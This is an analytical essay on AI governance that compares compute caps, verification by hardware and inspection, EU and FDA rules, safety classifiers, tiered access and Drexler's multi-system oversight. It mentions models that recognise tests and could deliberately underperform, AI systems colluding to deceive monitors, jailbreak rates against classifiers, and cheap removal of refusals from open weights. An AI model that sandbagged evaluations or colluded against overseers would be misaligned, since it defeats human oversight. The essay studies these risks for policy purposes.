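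The most direct check would be a meter on the chip. In one design, each chip contains thousands of security blocks that count down an allowance of operations and disable the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add only 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Another design seals the AI chip in a case with a second processor that supervises it. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to withstand a dishonest owner. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become common enough.

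| Task | Ready now | Needs engineering | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Trade data and export controls | Chip register, location checks by software | Location checks that resist physical tampering |
| Watching data centres | Visits and electricity meters | Reliable recognition of AI work from power use and other signals | Proof of what a large cluster computed that keeps the code secret |
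| Measuring a training run | Developers' reports, cloud companies' billing records | Identity checks on cloud customers | Repeating parts of a run, meters on chips |
| Stopping a run | Cloud companies cutting off a customer | Outside limits on the size of clusters | Off-switches inside chips |

Ansari emphasizes that the checks an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Until they are ready, a treaty would have to rely on people inside the data centres. Ansari also argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs ordinary firms more than compliance and leaves evidence when a government does it. A state laboratory could probably alter a few chips under a microscope, but not thousands. A more serious danger is that a government could have a hidden flaw built into every chip at the factory.

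### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at MIRI in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto, and a technical body would organize inspections.

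| Limit | Rule | Time to reach it with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP in a training run | The developer must report the run, and inspectors must approve and monitor it | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ FLOP in post-training | Ban on anything larger | About 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | Ban on anything larger | 2 years |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Owners must keep larger clusters in monitored facilities | Not applicable |

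Post-training here means any training run after a model's pretraining, and any further training of models older than the treaty. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed.

The limit on cluster size makes the limits on training harder to break. Anyone may own 16 H100s without telling the inspectors, but breaking the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit with them would take two years. Post-training is much less protected, because the same machines would pass its 10²³ FLOP limit in under eleven weeks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company could afford them.

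For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could examine the model during training and pause the run if it found worrying abilities. Countries would have 120 days to declare their larger clusters and move them to facilities that inspectors can visit.

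Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore put the ban a little below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could continue to use these, because the draft restricts training but not the ordinary use of existing models.

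The draft also restricts research that would make the caps ineffective, including work on better training methods for general models, ways to spread training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. It explicitly permits work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The technical body could approve runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety tests.

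These exceptions keep a tight cap on general models and set a looser one for narrow systems. Many narrow systems wouldn't need an exception. AlphaFold, for example, used so little computation that it would probably fall well below even the monitoring threshold. But a company could describe a huge general model as a medical one, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of the largest runs as well as count their operations.

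A country that broke the agreement could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with the United States and China sharing information.

### Thresholds in force

The compute thresholds now in law trigger duties and don't ban any training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. The California law has been in force since January 2026 and requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers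 and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). METR's *Notes* also list New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, among the rules for leading developers.

The US federal government also set a reporting threshold in an October 2023 executive order, which it revoked in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order still showed that cloud companies can report large training runs, though nobody tested whether the reports were complete or accurate.

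A computing threshold that triggers duties should probably rise over time, while one that triggers a ban should probably fall. About 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and as more do, the EU's duties apply to models well behind the leaders. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. A ban is supposed to keep everyone below some level of danger, so regulators have to lower its threshold as developers learn to reach that level with less computation.

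### What a count of operations misses

A training cap limits the amount of computation but not how the developer uses it. Pretraining on text mostly gives a model broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of operations to select for a high reward, which is where Goodhart failures arise. If a cap covered only the total, a developer could comply by training a smaller model on less text and using the rest of the allowance for reinforcement learning against a flawed proxy. That model might have less knowledge than a larger one but optimize harder.

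A cap on pretraining alone would encourage this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, in which each company would promise not to push loss below a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has one clear advantage over FLOP, because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the computation stays the same.

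Pretraining loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A cap meant to limit optimization could then increase reinforcement learning, the kind of optimization that does most to exploit a proxy. Outsiders would also have trouble checking a loss limit, because OpenAI measures loss on its own private code and another company's figure would not be comparable.

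Ansari describes several ways around a training threshold:

- *Fine-tuning* typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pretraining. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about three weeks.
- *Distillation* trains a small model on a larger one's answers. A developer could train a large "teacher" without ever releasing it, then sell a student that stays below the threshold.
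- *Splitting* divides one run into many. BLOOM's 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP could, in theory, look like 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP on different companies' machines.
- *Run-time computation* can make a finished model more capable without adding to its training total.

MIRI's draft partly closes these gaps. It caps post-training separately, and a ban on training large models would also prevent new large teachers. But existing large models could still serve as teachers, and most fine-tuning is far too small to reach the cap.

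The most serious gap is in run-time computation. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. They succeeded without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack.

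Still, renting 16 H100s for three and a half hours would cost only $168, assuming a price of $3 an hour for each. An enforced training ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have prevented a model this capable, but a training cap doesn't limit the use of a model that already exists.

### How long would a cap last?

Better training methods steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows how soon, at different rates, a developer could match a given model without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP.

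| Computation needed today | At 3 times less each year | At 10 times less | At 60 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

If Ansari's figures are right, on-chip meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread. In that time, the computation needed for a given ability would fall at least 400-fold, even at the slowest rate. A fixed cap might therefore be obsolete before the best means of enforcing it was ready.

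The cap itself might slow this progress, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining advances used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the total computation and hardware speed used in the original experiments for each. Limiting researchers to the computation used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the advances, as would limiting them to eight H100 chips.

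The most important advance in the set, the Transformer, also took little computation to develop. The published experiments for this design, which is behind nearly all of today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that in about 42 minutes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computation needed for training about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

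A cap on total computation would also block different research than a limit on hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model over many chips, needed almost no computation to test, but its developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. A limit of 16 H100s would have stopped them, even though a cap on total computation would not have. A quarter of the 36 advances needed negligible computation.

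Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true totals, including failed attempts, were higher. The count also omits advances at private companies. But researchers under a cap would probably learn to use less computation. The computation used for each new advance was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if this continued, the typical advance in 2028 would need around 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap might then slow research more than it would have in the past. But the evidence gives little reason to expect a cap alone to stop progress in training methods.

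Recent data from OpenAI suggest that progress may have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes the company's figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard way to express the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This need not mean that training methods are improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research with a large increase in computing power. A cap would have prevented any improvement that came from more computing power, but not improvement from better methods. If gw is right, the jump was partly a one-off, and extrapolating it would make caps look weaker than they are.

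Computation at run time is also getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to less than fivefold two years later.

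These figures are for running models, so they don't measure how quickly a training cap would fail. They also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't reduce the number of operations. The rate varies by test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites prices falling 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on another. Still, a fixed limit on run-time computation, such as the one Aguirre proposes, would allow increasingly capable work as models became more efficient. A limit on spending would weaken faster, since a dollar would also buy more operations.

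### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Supporters of caps reply that regulators can lower them. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest using a broad set of ability tests to decide when. If a new model matched an older one with half the computation, regulators would have a reason to halve the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to show that a model is safe, because the tests can miss unknown dangers, but comparing two models' efficiency is easier. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

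Lowering the cap would require monitoring smaller computers. If efficiency tripled each year, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, less than one after three, and a fifth of one after four. According to MIRI's summary, most home computers have a tenth to a third of the computing power of an H100, so inspectors would by then have to monitor people's home computers. If efficiency rose sixtyfold each year, this would happen within about a year. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

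They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue for it mainly because a treaty that limits only computing power will fail if better methods can replace computing power. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. The United States has a precedent in its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear research secret from the moment somebody did it.

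Nuclear weapons also require rare materials, whereas one person can test a training method on a few rented chips. Restrictions on people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves, as they increasingly do at the leading companies. These restrictions are therefore the least certain part of the plan, even though the caps depend on them.

Training across many sites creates a similar choice between a weak cap and more intrusion. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers in several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers had to synchronize only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic hard to recognize. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit on their size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Ansari also cites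 Mueller, who thinks that AI computing is just a form of distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Mueller's claim seems too strong for the largest models, because nobody has shown that scattered computers can keep up with the best data centres, but it may become true if efficiency keeps improving.

### When governments could lose the option

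Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines whether governments could still restrain AI later if they chose not to now. The paper identifies 15 developments that would make this harder, in four groups: losing track of chips, training thresholds that stop working, the creation of catastrophically dangerous models, and political obstacles. Barnett rates four of the 15 as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse.

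The five are better training methods, new approaches to AI that need much less computation, and a dangerous model being developed, being released, or spreading on its own. A government can rebuild a failed inspection programme, but it can't make researchers forget a method. It also can't prove that every copy of a model is gone. Ordinary training already creates many copies on many chips, and nobody has a way to verify that a developer has deleted them all.

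Barnett's argument depends most on the difference between the number of chips needed to train a model and the number needed to run it. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which would just fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the number anyone could own without inspection under MIRI's draft. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a home graphics chip were a year or less behind the leaders. By the time governments agreed that a model was dangerous, similar ones might be running on machines that no inspector knew about.

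Nobody knows in advance which chip sale, discovery or model will make restraint impossible, so Barnett advises governments to act early. Barnett recommends steps that would not stop anyone from training a model: tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, funding research on monitoring, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China.

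Barnett considers these steps a small burden compared with a ban, which is probably right for a chip register or reporting rules. Other steps would have larger drawbacks. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing from large cloud companies. That would make chips easier to count, but universities and small firms would then depend on a few companies, some of which compete with them. Ansari warns that central control of computing could also help established firms shut out rivals or help governments suppress research. A government that doubts it will ever want a cap has less reason to accept these drawbacks.

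The plan also assumes that existing models are safe enough for people to keep using. This assumption was easier to accept when MIRI published its draft in November 2025 than after the UK institute's test. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help build a model that could, or do either after modification. If one of today's models meets that definition, a cap on training comes too late for it, and inspectors would have to control which models run even on small clusters.

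## Can a limit on tasks be verified and enforced?

A cap on computing power limits something inspectors can count. To check a limit on tasks, they first need to know whether it restricts what a system is allowed to do or what it is able to do. Code, account settings and contracts record what a system is allowed to do. For example, an inspector can read that the utility company's coding agent isn't allowed to change the simulator's files, then confirm it by trying to change one from the agent's account.

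A model's competence leaves no such record. Nobody can reliably tell from its weights whether it could help design a virus, so inspectors have to test it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds a governance framework on this difference. The framework grades an agent's inherent capability on five levels, and the grade is one factor in deciding how much autonomy to allow.

### Why a failed test proves little

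A single success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because the testers may have worded the task badly, given up too early or left out a tool.

Suppose a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, someone who made 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that upper limit to 0.01%, the testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

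The calculation also assumes that the testers are as skilled and determined as an attacker. They can come closer to matching one by giving the model tools, removing its trained refusals, or training it on the subject before the test, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. But the model may still be capable of worse behaviour than any the testers find.

Some models also recognize tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 but didn't consider the results reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's output so often mentioned that it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test could also deliberately do badly on it.

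It is much easier to show that a system lacks an ability when it has no means of expressing that ability. For example, a program that can only output protein structures can't write a fraudulent email, and no testing is needed to confirm this. A limit on competence is therefore easier to verify in systems that developers built to be narrow than in general models that have had an ability removed.

### Laws that limit by use

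Most laws avoid this problem by regulating what people do with a system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that EU law bans, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

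A second category, high-risk uses, stays legal but will carry extra duties. It includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing borrowers and guiding surgical robots. The same program can fall into different categories depending on where it is used. EU law bans using software to read employees' emotions at work but treats emotion recognition as high-risk in other settings, so an inspector who had only the program couldn't tell which rule applied.

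The law therefore relies on a system's *intended purpose*, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This gives providers a reason to describe their systems as harmlessly as possible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this by classifying a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses only in the terms of service isn't enough, so a firm whose terms forbid using its product for recruitment but whose advertisements show it ranking job applicants would still be selling a high-risk system.

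Under the draft, a customer that changes an ordinary system's purpose and makes it high-risk can take on the provider's legal duties. AI systems that form one larger system, including groups of cooperating agents, are assessed together, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by dividing a task among them. But the guidelines are not binding, and providers classify their own systems, subject to supervision by national authorities.

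High-risk uses are also the part of the law that the EU has delayed most. The EU's Council gave final approval to an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

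Enforcement of the bans is further along. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor would share enforcement, which was due to begin on that date. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has since also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

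### How the EU decides that a model is general

Rules for general-purpose AI models need a test of generality, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that it isn't feasible to list precisely which abilities make a model general-purpose. Instead, they treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

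The EU therefore estimates a model's breadth partly from the computation used to train it. The Commission calls this an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech passes both parts of the test, because it produces text and used ten times the threshold. But it doesn't count as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A chess or weather model trained with as much computation fails the part about output. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it does a wide range of tasks competently.

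These exceptions are sensible, but they again require proof that a model lacks certain abilities. For the transcription model, the training data and the form of the output are good evidence of this. A large language model that its developer calls a legal specialist would be much harder to judge, because most such specialists started as general models and may keep their other abilities.

This part of the law doesn't cover most changes to a finished model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less than that, but it can teach a model a new skill or remove its refusals.

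### Approval for one stated use

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft require the manufacturer to show that a product does one stated job. They then approve it for that job only, without anyone having to prove that it can't do anything else.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices by comparing each with a device already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the two must be substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and tested performance. A manufacturer that later changes its device generally has to apply again, unless the change follows a plan the FDA accepted in advance.

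This system has handled a lot of narrow AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list, none of which used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. That doesn't show the FDA would refuse one. In March 2026 it gave a patient-facing generative application "breakthrough" status, which is not an approval. But the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, which suits a program that looks for tumours in scans better than a chatbot that can discuss anything.

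Intended use also determines whether the FDA has any authority. US law doesn't treat software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle as a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A developer can therefore sometimes avoid approval by making weaker claims.

Aviation regulators want to know the conditions in which a system will be used as well as its purpose. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) describes the evidence it expects to see that a system works safely within a "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for. A tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but EASA warns that simply putting a human in the loop is not enough.

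Approval for a stated use works well in aviation partly because a component stays where engineers installed it and is hard to repurpose. A general model can move from one use to another with a single new instruction, so a regulator who approved it for one use would also need a way to restrict it to that use.

### Classifiers and vetted users

Companies that run a model on their own computers can enforce limits on each request. Many use a *classifier*, a second model that checks requests and answers, and blocks those about forbidden subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A classifier restricts what the main model may do without changing its abilities.

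A classifier's two important error rates are the share of harmful requests it misses and the share of legitimate requests it blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports both for an updated system that Anthropic built after an early prototype refused far too many legitimate requests. Of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past the safeguards, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. On a sample of ordinary traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the cost of running the model by about 24%.

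Even a low rate of wrongful blocking can affect many people if harmful requests are rare. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous. By Anthropic's figures, the classifiers would stop nine or ten of them and wrongly block about 3,800 other requests, or roughly 400 legitimate requests for each dangerous one stopped. Missed requests also matter, because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 16 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can suspend an account after the first few, so the success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to how long a determined attacker would need.

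Cybersecurity is particularly difficult for classifiers because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Both may ask a model to find the flaw in a piece of code, whether to exploit it or repair it. Developers have therefore released some of their most cyber-capable models only to vetted users. Vetting uses evidence that a classifier doesn't have, such as who the customer is and which systems they are responsible for. It also leads to different mistakes. A criminal may steal a trusted user's password, and a volunteer who maintains important free software may not qualify.

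Outsiders can only partly verify a limit that a company enforces with a classifier. A regulator could open ordinary accounts and send harmful test requests to measure how many get through. To measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, the regulator would need a sample of real traffic, which contains users' private conversations. Neither check would reveal whether the company's staff or a government customer used the model with the classifier turned off.

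### Checks between rival states

A state can order companies in its own territory to open their records, but not companies in a rival state. Barnett describes two ways for rivals to monitor each other's use of dangerous models. Inspectors could check the chips for forbidden work, such as weapons development or research on better AI, or they could confirm that the chips run only approved models. If states didn't trust these methods, they could let each other see all their work or switch the chips off. The weaknesses in the table below are mostly inference.

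| Method | What inspectors learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for forbidden work | What kind of work the chips are doing | Work in disguise, or divided into harmless-looking parts |
| Confirming approved models | Which model is running | Harmful use of an approved model |
| Full sight of all work | Everything on the monitored chips, including trade and military secrets | Work on chips that nobody declared |
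| Switching the chips off | That the declared chips are idle | Work on chips that nobody declared |

Looking for forbidden work is the more direct check, but it is very intrusive because inspectors or their software would have to examine the content of the work to judge its purpose. Measuring electricity use wouldn't be enough, since a model uses its chips in much the same way to answer a question about a virus as one about bread. Even the content might not reveal the purpose, because much of the work on a vaccine would look like work on a biological weapon.

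Checking which model is running should reveal less. A chip could produce a digital fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and inspectors could compare it with a list of approved fingerprints without reading anyone's questions. This works only if every approved model is safe for every user. A general model that can do both permitted and forbidden work would pass the check whichever it was doing. A list of narrow models would give much more assurance, because inspectors could then infer a lot about the task from the model.

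Neither method is ready. Barnett notes that chip monitoring has to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. The most sensitive chips may also be in military data centres that no government wants to open to inspectors. The START treaties offer some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a record of what a government asks its AI systems would reveal what that government is thinking about, which inspectors don't learn by counting missiles.

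### When anyone can download the model

All these permission limits require someone to control the computer that runs the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, each user can run a copy without the classifier, the vetting or the logs. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the developer can no longer do with a downloaded copy, including monitor or slow its use, revoke access, correct a fault or withdraw the model.

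Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are copied, but they are easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a 70-billion-parameter model, for less than $200 of computing. Another experiment needed only about a hundred training examples. Researchers have also removed refusals from a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service, but there the developer can notice the attempt and cut off the customer.

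A safety test of the published model therefore doesn't cover the versions people make from it. O'Brien and colleagues showed in experiments that the effects of filtering training data last longer.

The law can still be enforced against users of downloaded models, but only if they can be found. EU rules let an open-source licence include reasonable safeguards against high-risk uses. A company that ignored those safeguards would risk a lawsuit, but an anonymous user would risk very little.

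Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed ones can work. On common benchmarks, the best open models are about three to twelve months behind the leading models, depending on the ability. This lag suggests that if a company reserves a cyber-capable model for vetted users, everyone else may have something similar within a year. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

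### Access in three tiers

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access based on risk, so that the most dangerous models never become downloadable. The first tier, for learning, would offer deliberately limited systems that anyone could use or download anonymously. The second, for research and development, would require identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. The third would cover the most powerful systems. Only vetted organizations could use them, full records would be kept, and the weights would not be public.

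An independent body would grade each system on four scales:

- *Capability*, judged by training computation, benchmarks and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities.
- *Autonomy*, from 0 for a system that only responds to prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs.
- *Domain*, which raises the grade of systems for areas such as biological design, defence or financial markets.
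- *Use and safety*, which covers the system's declared purpose and the evidence that its safeguards work.

The highest grade on any scale determines the tier. A fairly weak model that controls a power grid would go into the third tier because of its domain. A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the first tier by calling it a teaching aid. The main weakness of laws based on intended purpose is that they allow this kind of relabeling.

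Setting the tier by the highest grade is cautious, but it means that an error on any one scale can make the tier too strict. If each of the four scales had an independent 5% chance of grading a harmless system too high, about 19% of harmless systems would end up in too strict a tier. The rule also gives little protection against too lenient a tier when a system is dangerous in only one respect. If the capability tests miss a dangerous skill and the other three grades are ordinary, the system stays in a tier that is too lenient.

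The proposal gives no numerical boundaries between its tiers, so a regulator would still have to set them, which is the hardest part. None of its scales counts the computing power a user may spend on a job, though the same model can do far more with more of it. Toh and Jain acknowledge that the plan depends on a young science of testing, concentrates powerful AI in fewer hands, and can't stop leaks or developers in countries that don't take part. They expect it to make the spread of the most powerful models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

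### Which limit is easier to enforce?

The table compares a compute cap with the two kinds of limit on tasks. The entries are judgements, and they assume that governments want to enforce the limit.

| | Compute cap | Limit on use or permissions | Limit on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the line | High, since it is a number of FLOP | High for a listed tool, low for a purpose such as "medical research" | Low, except for systems with very restricted outputs |
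| Cost of inspection | High at first, but concentrated on chips and large data centres | Low for one system, high for thousands of systems and users | High, because experts have to test each model and its modified versions |
| Ease of evasion | Difficult for large training runs, easier through distillation or run-time computing | Difficult for a company with public customers, easy for an anonymous user of a downloaded model | Difficult where filtering removed the knowledge, easier where training only hid it |
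| Durability | Weakens every year as training methods improve | Bans on uses last, but controls on a hosted model may matter only until an open one catches up | Can last for one model, but doesn't bind the next developer |

A compute cap is more precise than a ban on particular uses, but it doesn't always separate harmful systems from harmless ones. The transcription model used ten times as much computation as the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, yet it is harmless in most respects. A ban on social scoring is vaguer, but it specifies the harm, and its meaning doesn't change as AI becomes more efficient. The list of bans does need additions, though. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its ban on generating intimate images without consent took effect more than two years later.

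Regulating uses also means inspecting far more things than regulating models. Only about 30 models had passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold by 2025, while a single American agency has authorized more than 1,600 AI medical devices. A regulator of uses therefore has to rely much more on companies' own assessments and on complaints.

Complaints work well against banks, schools and employers, which are easy to find and keep records. A rejected applicant, for example, has a reason to report an illegal hiring system. But nobody outside a secret weapons laboratory would know enough to complain about it. A cap on computing could stop such a laboratory from training its own powerful model, if inspectors can find its chips. A limit on uses could stop it only after the model existed and somebody discovered what the laboratory was doing with it.

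The limits also differ in what their enforcement would expose. A government with a chip register knows where computers are, and inspections of data centres mostly affect large companies. Checking what people use AI for can mean reading their questions, and enforcing a limit on tasks for downloaded models would mean looking inside privately owned computers. Scher and colleagues thought it wrong even to monitor home computers for illegal training, and monitoring what people ask AI would reveal much more.

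## Why do researchers prefer one limit to the other?

Researchers who know the same experiments still disagree about which limit to rely on. Those who favour scope limits mostly think that strong optimization is useful and that people can contain it. Those who favour intensity limits mostly expect that people will leave a gap in any set of restrictions and that a system that searches hard enough will find it.

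### Strong optimization inside a boundary

Drexler's recent essays go further than his 2019 report. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that people could use superintelligent abilities without trusting any single AI system. Several systems would compete to propose plans and criticize them. People would choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialized agents would carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and schedule, while further systems monitored the work and reported to people.

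One objection is that the systems might collude. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and can see each other's actions. Developers can make it harder by using many differently trained systems, with few channels between them and critics who can each expose a bad plan. If ten critics check a plan and each has an independent 20% chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. If the critics are ten copies of one model, though, the chance could be close to 20%. The argument therefore depends on variety among the systems, which is hard to get if the same few general models perform most of the tasks.

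Drexler prefers to limit what AI systems may do because he believes that open-ended goals, rather than ability itself, make them seek power. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that evolution favoured organisms that preserved themselves, whereas developers train models to perform tasks. If developers can avoid giving systems open-ended goals, they don't need to limit how hard those systems optimize. He also thinks people will need very capable AI to make other AI safe, so weakening it could do harm.

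*How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that Drexler says little about when people might still want agents. One likely case is an owner who wants a single agent to earn as much money as possible with almost no supervision.

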